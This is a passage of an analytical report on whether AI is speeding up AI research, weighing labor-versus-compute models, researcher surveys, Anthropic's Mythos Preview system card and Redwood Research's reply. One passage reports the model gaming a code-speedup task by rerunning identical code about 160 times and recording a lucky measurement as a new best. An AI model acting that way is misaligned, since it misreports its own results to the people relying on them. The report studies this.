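AutomatedCorp has only one chip per researcher, so its advantage depends on learning from small runs. Those who argue that compute is a bottleneck reply that the growth in compute since 2012 is weak evidence, because the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with it.

The forecaster answered that the company could aim for a smaller final model. If it planned a training run of about 10^25 operations, it would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, which he considered equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but it could test ideas at nearly full size. An H100 does very roughly 10^22 useful training operations a year, so AutomatedCorp's compute would be enough for about 10,000 runs of 10^25 operations but only about ten runs of 10^28.

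Critics doubt that such a company would make the same discoveries. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to tool use or reasoning models, because the models were too weak for the methods to show any effect. One of Forethought's five made the same point about learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, said in an interview that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale, so developers have to keep testing them in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two scale-dependent innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

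These examples are a serious problem for a company confined to tiny models, but less so for one that works at 10^25 operations, because models of that size already respond to human feedback and use tools. AutomatedCorp would miss the methods that work only on still larger models, and those methods are unknown.

### Automating half of the work

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) covers a smaller change, the automation of some research tasks within five years. Owen spoke to eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, who all expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to drive automation. They described choosing hypotheses as vital but quick, and said engineering takes up their time.

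Two participants expected AI agents to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest effects, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 estimated that their own gains were already larger than that.

Owen also showed the researchers two sample tasks: changing how a model's attention mechanism works and fixing a bug in code that runs on GPUs. Six of the eight thought that AI able to do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their hours. One said automating the first task would save hours or days in a project of several months. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) does not convert hours saved into progress. It describes the effect on whole projects as unclear, because compute may run short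 and extra output on today's tasks may be worth less and less.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert surveys, also ran a pilot study with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other forecasting questions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The growth in effective compute between two models is how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt them.

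The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was an unlikely cause and improvements after pretraining were the most likely one. If algorithms account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, a threefold overall speed-up requires algorithms to improve five times as fast. With the mean exponent from Forethought's interviews, that fivefold increase takes somewhat less than 200 times the labor.

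These percentages combine two judgments, when AI will be able to do research and how much that will speed things up. The conditional forecasts come closer to isolating the second. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Most experts apparently did not think that outperforming humans on month-long projects would be enough for a threefold acceleration.

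METR calls the results only suggestive because some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Only five of the eight experts had a degree or research experience in a relevant technical field.

Later events give some reason to trust the lower figure less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after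 the survey closed, although one reader noted that it had solved just five of 15 problems. However, underestimating test scores doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the returns to labor, since models can improve faster than expected because companies spent more on training.

### Twice the staff on the same chips

For today's multipliers, it would be more useful to ask how much faster algorithms would improve with double the staff and the same compute. No survey published in 2026 appears to have asked this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 250 people how much sooner AI would bring a discovery in their own field that would otherwise take ten years, but the question did not hold other resources fixed.

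*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) came closest to asking how labor affects progress. It asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been with half the researcher effort, or with slower falls in the cost of compute, among other changes. Halving researcher effort had one of the smallest effects. But the question covered a decade, and depletion makes lasting changes in effort matter little over so long a period. If effort triples every year, it doubles in less than eight months, so a field with half the effort would end the decade less than eight months behind. The survey result is therefore compatible with almost any λ.

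According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the newest round of the same survey, published in September 2026, uses answers that researchers gave in December 2024, and staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed participants about the effect of more compute rather than more labor. 51.2% expected unlimited compute to at least double the rate of progress, while almost half expected less than a doubling. If the latter group was right, researchers were the scarcer input at that time. The largest training runs have since grown much larger, so the balance between labor and compute may have changed.

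Managers could draw more on experience to answer a question about doubling staff, because frontier companies have recently doubled their staff about once a year. The exponents from Forethought's five interviews imply that a doubling would make algorithms improve between 1.07x and 1.45x as fast, with a mean of 1.24x. If ρ is below zero, these figures are too low, because scarce chips reduce the gain from a 900-fold increase more than the gain from a doubling. A manager might be able to tell a 7% gain from a 45% gain. But companies usually buy chips while they hire, so even experienced managers have rarely seen staff double while compute stayed the same.

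## Reported uplift at AI companies compared with measured progress

In the April 2026 system card (a long safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI and that its models' scores were rising faster than before. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

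### The threshold and the fourfold figure

Anthropic made this comparison because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme.

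Only acceleration that AI causes counts towards the threshold. A company that doubled its chips and staff might improve its models faster without any feedback loop. With everything else constant, Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling headcount or code written per hour.

The fourfold figure is the geometric mean of survey answers that varied widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes what appears to be the same survey, a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated about 4x as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude the extra dashboards and cleanup jobs that inflate many estimates. Anthropic still expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question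 and developers tend to overestimate what AI does for them.

Anthropic argues that a 4x uplift does not mean 4x progress, or even 2x, because researchers also need compute to test ideas at scale. On its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, doubling the rate of progress would "require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x.

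Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind this argument, but readers can roughly infer them from its figures. If progress rises as a power of uplift and 40x uplift gives 2x progress, the exponent is about 0.19, and 4x uplift gives 1.3x progress. The result is nearly the same if this relationship applies only to algorithms and algorithms account for half or two thirds of progress. Anthropic therefore seems to think AI was speeding up its overall progress by about 30%.

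### What a true fourfold multiplier would do

Ryan Greenblatt's reply for Redwood Research questions both the uplift figure and the conversion. If every employee really did four hours of work per hour, he would expect much faster progress than Anthropic does. He assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, a true 4x labor multiplier makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress, overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast.

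He is unsure of the exponents and also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies each one with the same two-thirds share for algorithms. The top row uses the exponent that reproduces Anthropic's 40x.

| Exponent on labor | Overall progress at 1.55x labor | At 4x | At 40x | Labor needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fits Anthropic's 40x) | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2.0x | 39x |
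| 0.3 | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2.4x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.2x | 1.8x | 5.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.2x | 2.1x | 9.2x | 3.7x |

The 1.55x column is Greenblatt's low-confidence guess at the true serial labor acceleration from Mythos Preview. He puts the acceleration at about 1.75x for research engineering alone, and thinks the estimates of Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail are closer to 1.5x than to 4x. With his constants, a 1.55x acceleration makes overall progress about 1.2x as fast. He and Anthropic disagree about both the labor multiplier and how to convert it, but their estimates of how fast the company was progressing are almost the same.

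The disagreement still matters for later models. If the exponent is 0.25, staff could become ten times as productive again before Anthropic reached its threshold. If it is 0.55 and the true multiplier is 1.55x, labor would have to become about 3.4 times as productive. At an exponent of 0.7, a true 4x multiplier would already exceed the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds only if the exponent is low or the reported gain is well above the true one, and Anthropic gives readers no way to check the exponent.

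Greenblatt asked Anthropic what question it had put to staff, how long they spent answering, and what its leaders believed the multiplier was. If he became convinced that the multiplier was really 4x, his median estimate for when AI could replace a company's software engineers would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

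METR raises a similar doubt in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an earlier risk report and models up to Claude Opus 4.6, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also argues that Anthropic's earlier report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic considers this possibility in the Mythos Preview system card and judges it unlikely by default. It reasons that so much talent and compute already go into improving models that a dramatic speed-up would require AI that can replace many senior researchers or is extremely skilled in a few core areas, and that staff would notice such abilities.

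### What staff see besides their own speed

Anthropic bases its conclusion mainly on daily use of Mythos Preview. Its automated research tests no longer help rule out a large speed-up, since the model beats the top human thresholds on them. After talking to employees and watching their work, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. People said its weaknesses included managing a vague task for a week, checking its own work, and taste.

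Output can rise without much progress. In one case, a user asked the model to speed up some code. After finishing the real optimization, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

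Code volume is an even poorer measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8x as many lines a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code by May. Anthropic says 8x almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In the same few months, it reported 4x the output but estimated that its progress was well under twice as fast.

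The better evidence of a larger effect concerns judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with what the researcher did. It rated Mythos Preview's next step better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. This does not show that the model is the better researcher, because Anthropic picked moments where the person chose badly. On 127 other moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. But continued improvement in this kind of judgment would be important, because better choices get more research progress out of the same chips.

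### The bend in Anthropic's capability scores

Benchmark scores are harder to inflate than opinions, so Anthropic also looked for acceleration in its models' abilities. It built a private version of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then fitted one line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. If the score rose 10 points a year before that date and 20 points a year after, the slope ratio would be 2.

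With three different dates, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Taken alone, this looks like the doubling that the threshold describes. The public index has risen in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling its slope means overall progress is roughly twice as fast.

Anthropic does not think AI caused the bend. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, who said they made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The conversion is also evidence against AI as the cause. If a fourfold gain speeds up overall progress by 1.3x, then earlier and weaker models cannot have produced a ratio of 1.86. With Greenblatt's constants, a true 4x gain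 could almost explain the lowest ratio, but the researchers did not have Mythos Preview when they made the advances.

Anthropic adds that the slope of the capability trend up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models and does not measure Mythos Preview's own contribution. Redwood Research considers this argument backward, because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one would presumably cause a larger one, which is a reason for more concern. Anthropic is right about the timing, however, since any capability trend lags the tools that help produce it.

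Measured progress can lag a research speedup by months. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each scoring four points higher than the last, and fixes each model's recipe two months before release. One of these models doubles the pace of research from the day it comes out. The next model's recipe reflects two months of research at the ordinary pace and two at double speed, so it gains six points instead of four. The model after that, released eight months after the speedup began, is the first to gain the full eight points. With error bars of a few points, the company might need another release or two to be confident of the change.

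Other factors can hide an effect for longer. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's data are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is uncertain and any sudden gain is hard to measure. AI may also improve skills that the benchmarks do not cover, or reduce the cost of running models, which ability scores do not measure.

The same trend can bend upward without help from AI. A company may hire faster, buy more chips, or make one unusual discovery, as Anthropic believes it did. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could also make the same model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic therefore treats a steady trend as evidence against AI-driven acceleration, and a bend only as a reason to investigate. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that the company's pace had about doubled. This made it more important to identify the cause, but the second bend is no better evidence of the cause than the first.

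### When AI takes the easy improvements

A large gain in output can also produce only a brief jump in progress. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low branches. The robot may pick apples that people had missed, but after that it can pick no more until someone builds a taller robot.

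The other models in this report describe the state of an algorithm by a single number, its efficiency. In the apple-picking model, it also matters which improvements are left. With q for the share of improvements that agents can reach,

improvements left = q × e^(−uH − vG) + (1 − q) × e^(−uH)

H is the money spent on people and G is the money spent on agents. People find improvements at speed u and agents at speed v. The first term covers easy improvements, which both can find, and the second covers hard ones, which only people can find. A laboratory should spend on agents first, because they are cheap and fast, then move money back to people once an extra dollar spent on agents yields no more improvements than one spent on people.

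Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements, people find half of what is left every year, and a new agent finds 30 of them almost at once.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first month | 6 | 34 |
| Found in the second month | 5 | 4 |
| Left after one year | 50 | 35 |
| Left after two years | 25 | 17.5 |

A survey in the first month would show almost six times the usual output. In the second month, the laboratory finds slightly fewer improvements than it would have without the agent, because fewer remain. After that, it stays about six months ahead of where it would have been, and people make the same proportional progress as before. This differs from depletion in the standard equation because the agent uses up only the improvements it can find.

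Published examples from 2025 and 2026 are mostly consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent work for about two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real and he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems helped set four of the recent records. Two of those cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, cut it by 21%.

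Anthropic's most striking test result may be of the same sort. The test asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made the code about 52x as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4x as fast. As Anthropic points out, the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and it does not measure a speed-up of real training.

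Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in early 2026 agents could add between a week's and a month's worth of professional work to an already well-optimized algorithm. A second run would not add another week or month. They expect agents to find less in pretraining, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at scale, and more in prompts and the software around a finished model, where agents can test ideas easily. An equation in Cunningham and colleagues shows how such unevenness can limit the overall gain. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls only to 55% of its original level, a gain of 1.8x. No improvement to that process alone could give more than 2x.

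Individual jumps in progress may not be visible from outside a company. Companies release models often, and each model can reach more improvements than the last. People's discoveries also open up new easy improvements, and AI helps people as well as working alone. Many small jumps would then look like steady acceleration. This would last only as long as each new model reached further than the one before. For the process to sustain itself without people, the improvements that one generation newly reaches must extend the next generation's reach by a larger amount than the previous increase. For example, if agents go from reaching 30% of improvements to 40%, the additional improvements must bring the next generation above 50%.

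Cunningham and Shetty present this version of their model as a proof of concept. It leaves out agents speeding up people's work, the scarce chips that experiments need, and agents' ability to steer their search towards promising areas. Much of the reported 4x probably comes from people working with AI, which is not in the model, so the model applies best to claims about what agents find alone.

### Three factors in a feedback loop

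Anthropic's threshold is about how much faster AI makes progress today. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They take the returns to research, r, to be about 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and compute.

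The last quantity comes from a regression across models trained with different amounts of compute. ECI scores rise by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for ten times the compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise scores just as more compute does. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity. The product reaches 1 if that quantity is 1/6.5, which gives their 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

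To see whether this is plausible, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift at the start and 4x at the end. The gain per point is then

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

With r at 1, the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. Suppose people find a 10% improvement in algorithms. It raises the next model's score by about 0.6 points, which adds about 5.5% to research effort and in time yields another 5.5% improvement in algorithms. The following round yields about 3%, and later rounds yield progressively less.

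AI can speed up algorithmic progress even when the product is below 1, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. If each round of improvement returns 56% of the one before, all the rounds together come to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original improvement. Algorithms would then eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, as long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates and the gain per point stays at 9%.

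### What would change the verdict

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they use it because the product stays below 1 even at that value. The figure is also a multiplier on labor, while the formula needs one on research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent converts 4x to 2.15x, which lowers the gain per point to about 5%. The staff rated Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point is even smaller.

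Other changes move the verdict in the opposite direction. The rate of algorithmic progress is unsettled, and at the highest published estimate, 10x a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the reported 4x would pass. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, during which AI went from barely helping to helping a lot, so the latest points probably added more than the early ones. If the final doubling of uplift had taken only four points, the recent gain would be 17% per point.

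| Changed assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| 4x labor gives only 2.15x research effort | 15% | 5% | No |
| Research effort grows 6x a year, not 3x | 25% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Both 10x a year and 2.15x effort | 7% | 5% | No |
| Final doubling of uplift took four points | 15% | 17% | Yes |

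The third row matters because laboratories now run far more AI assistants than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this growth because it was small until recently. If it counts as research effort and efficiency still only triples each year, returns to research are below 1. The figure of 6.5 could also be too high for a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute, because some algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs.

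The middle quantity, the gain in research effort per point, can also be estimated without surveys. Suppose a model that scores one point higher is equivalent to 15–30% more copies of the old one, a range that Cunningham and colleagues derive from studies of how far extra computing at run time can make up for less training. The gain is then that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least about half, and at the low end of the range it would have to be the whole budget. If the share were a tenth, the gain would be 1.5–3%. An AI company could work out its share from its own accounts.

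Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work that takes months to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but broad usefulness might not. Growing revenue, on the other hand, could speed up progress by paying for more chips, which the calculation holds fixed.

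Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is very loose and meant as a first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Newer surveys do little to narrow the range. If the informal 12x that Anthropic employees gave in October measured the same thing as the 4x in March, effort per person would have tripled, which would clear the 15% threshold if the newer model scored at most about seven points more than Mythos Preview. But METR discounted those polls, and a tripling of self-rated productivity does not show that research effort tripled.

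## One labor multiplier under different assumptions

Anthropic and Greenblatt applied different exponents to the same fourfold multiplier and estimated that overall progress would speed up by about 1.3x and 1.75x. To see how much such choices matter, one can put several labor multipliers through a single formula and change one value at a time:

progress multiplier = [α + (1 − α) m^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

This formula gives the immediate speed-up in algorithmic progress when labor rises by a factor of m and experiment compute stays the same. It raises labor to the power λ, the crowding exponent, then combines the result with compute in a CES function. When ρ is 0, it reduces to m^(λ(1 − α)). No published model uses exactly this formula, and the numbers in the tables below are original calculations, not anyone's forecasts.

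For example, suppose labor increases tenfold, with λ = 0.5, ρ = −0.65 and α = 0.5. Then 10^(−0.325) is 0.473, the average of 0.473 and 1 is 0.737, and 0.737^(−1.54) is 1.6, so algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast.

### The values and the results

A λ of 1 means no crowding and is the most favorable assumption in use. The AI Futures Model uses 0.5, between the 0.4 measured on chess software and Forethought's 0.6.

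The four values of ρ come from models that apply it to different things. Forethought sets ρ to 0, as does METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model uses −0.155 for labor and compute. Epoch AI's GATE uses −0.65 between different kinds of work across the whole economy. The AI Futures Model uses −2 between coding tasks, so here it only represents the view that extra labor is nearly useless without more experiments. α is 0.5, as in Forethought's model.

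| λ | ρ | 2x labor | 4x labor | 10x labor | 100x labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4x | 2.0x | 3.2x | 10x |
| 1 | −0.155 | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.9x | 6.7x |
| 1 | −0.65 | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 1 | −2 | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 0.5 | −0.155 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.9x |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.4x |

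The eight rows range from 1.15x to 1.41x for a doubling of labor and from 1.4x to 10x for a hundredfold increase. The grid doesn't cover every published estimate. With λ at 1, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would give 4.6x for ten times the labor.

### A reported fourfold multiplier

If a company's labor multiplier really is 4, its algorithmic progress ranges from 1.3x to 2.0x the old rate across the grid's eight rows. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress is 1.1x to 1.5x as fast.

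The half of the grid that applies depends on whether the multiplier comes from faster work or more people. If each researcher does four hours of work per hour, the rows with λ = 1 fit best, because λ does not reduce gains in speed. If there are four times as many researchers, the rows with λ at 0.5 or slightly above apply.

The multiplier may be a larger source of error than ρ. Greenblatt guessed the true figure was 1.55x. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.155, replacing 4x with 1.55x cuts the gain in speed from 40% to 11%. Keeping 4x and changing ρ from 0 to −2 cuts it only from 41% to 26%. At this size of multiplier, a better survey would probably help a forecaster more than a better estimate of ρ.

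The formula also gives the labor needed to reach a target speed. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to be 3x faster.

| Target for algorithmic progress | λ | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 | 4x labor | 4.3x | 7.3x | out of reach |
| 2x | 0.5 | 16x labor | 19x | 53x | out of reach |
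| 3x | 1 | 9x labor | 11x | out of reach | out of reach |
| 3x | 0.5 | 81x labor | 127x | out of reach | out of reach |

With equal weights on labor and compute, no amount of labor can double algorithmic progress if ρ is −1 or lower. Someone who believes compute is this strong a bottleneck should therefore expect that Anthropic will never reach its threshold through labor alone.

Anthropic's estimate that it would need about 40x falls between the 9x and 81x in the column for ρ = 0. Forethought's median values, a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, give 39x. Anthropic has not published its exponents, so the match may be a coincidence, but it does mean its estimate is ordinary for these models.

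### A different weight on compute

OpenAI's spending figures are compatible with a compute weight α anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84, so the next table repeats the row with λ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155 for different values of α.

| α | 2x labor | 4x labor | 10x labor | 100x labor | Labor needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.2x | 4.6x | 7.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.9x | 19x |
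| 0.7 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 211x |

The right-hand column is the most sensitive to the assumptions. Two people who agree on λ and ρ but disagree about whether compute has a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 could differ by a factor of almost 30 on how much labor it takes to double the rate of progress. With α at 0.7 and ρ at −0.65, the rate of progress can never rise by more than a factor of 1.7.

METR's ranges fall mostly towards the bottom of this table. In Kwa's model, labor has between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labor and compute, and the two weights add up to between 0.8 and 1. The exponent on labor, λ(1 − α) in the formula above, is then between about 0.1 and 0.35. A fourfold labor multiplier would make algorithmic progress 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would take between 7 and roughly 1,400 times the labor.

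Kwa also assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. In his model, people move to the remaining tasks, which gives a labor multiplier between 1.33x and 2x. Together, both ranges imply that AI was making algorithms improve between 3% and 27% faster at the time.

### Where the crowding exponent goes

So far λ has applied to labor alone, inside the bracket. The growth economists' original equation applies it to all research effort, which puts it outside:

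progress multiplier = [α + (1 − α) m^ρ]^(λ/ρ)

With λ at 0.5, moving it changes the results as follows.

| ρ | 10x labor, λ inside | 10x labor, λ outside | 100x labor, λ inside | 100x labor, λ outside | Labor for 2x progress, λ inside | Labor for 2x progress, λ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 3.2x | 16x | 16x |
| −0.155 | 1.7x | 1.7x | 2.9x | 2.6x | 19x | 23x |
| −0.65 | 1.6x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 1.6x | 53x | out of reach |
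| −2 | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.2x | out of reach | out of reach |

The two versions agree when ρ is 0. When ρ is negative, the outside version is always more pessimistic because it also takes the square root of the ceiling. At ρ = −0.65, this lowers the ceiling from 2.9x to 1.7x, so a doubling that takes 53 times the labor in the other version is impossible in the outside version. Two models with the same α, λ and ρ can therefore differ on whether a given speedup is possible.

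The placement of λ also changes how much extra compute speeds up progress. When ρ is 0, ten times the chips with the same staff makes progress 1.8x as fast if λ is outside and 3.2x as fast if it is inside. Putting λ outside assumes that experiments crowd each other just as people do, which is reasonable if many experiments test the same idea.

Forethought uses both versions in one paper. Its general equation applies the exponent λ to all research effort, but its calculation of the initial speed-up applies λ only to headcount. The same 900-fold rise in labor can therefore give a speed-up of either 7.7x or 15x.

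### Which parameter matters when

The baseline for the next table is λ = α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155, with λ inside the bracket. Each entry is the ratio between the results at one parameter's least and most favorable values, with the other parameters held at baseline.

| Parameter and range | 2x labor | 10x labor | 100x labor | 10,000x labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, 0.5 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
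| α, 0.7 to 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| ρ, −2 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

At the labor multipliers companies report today, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends mostly on λ and α and very little on ρ. The effect of ρ becomes about as large as theirs at a multiplier of around 100x, and is the largest of the three at 10,000x. If λ is close to 1, ρ becomes the most important parameter at a smaller multiplier, because crowding then reduces the effective increase in labor less.

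This ranking depends on the assumed ranges. Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the choice of ρ changes the result at 10,000x by only a factor of 1.7, and λ and α matter more throughout. Davidson and the skeptics disagree about whether values such as −0.65 are plausible.

The returns to research, r, matter only as the speed-up fades. Suppose algorithms would improve 3x a year without AI, λ is 0.5, and a one-time gain in labor, which then stays constant, initially doubles the pace.

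| r | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventual lead, in years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.2x | 1.1x | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 2.5 |

After a year, the laboratory with an r of 2 still has 61% extra speed, and the one with an r of 0.5 has 20%. In the long run, the lead is proportional to r. When forecasting where algorithms will be in two or three years, r matters at least as much as λ.

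### Tests by the modelers, and public calculators

The modelers mostly tested how their assumptions affect forecast dates, not the conversion. In METR's model, β and the ease of automation are the two most influential parameters, but neither alone delays 99% automation of AI research past 2036 unless its value is extreme. With a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the model still reaches 99% automation in 2034. For the ease of automation alone to delay it past 2036, raising AI's share of tasks from 50% to 73% would have to take a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

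METR's simulations also suggest when ρ might matter. Compute per worker, counting both people and AI systems, is much lower than today if 99% automation comes around 2030, but about the same if it comes around 2035. Kwa's assumption that ρ is 0 is therefore fairly safe in the slow scenarios but much less safe in the fast ones, which worry people most.

Forethought varied the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. Doubling the initial speed-up halves the length of the whole software intelligence explosion and doubles its peak speed, so any mistake in the conversion from labor directly affects the forecast. Higher returns make progress accelerate for longer, but software then nears its limits sooner, so the returns fall faster.

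Forethought drew r_cog, its version of the returns, and the combined exponent p at random, rather than drawing β and λ separately. It did this because past data are informative about r_cog, so a higher guess for λ ought to raise the guess for β. For the same reason, changing λ alone in someone else's model, with β fixed, may produce a value of r that the data rule out.

In the AI Futures Model, the time from full coding automation to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. Several other parameters can extend this period beyond six and a half years, including the maximum speed-up from unlimited coding labor, which reflects ρ and α.

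Readers can try their own values in several public tools:

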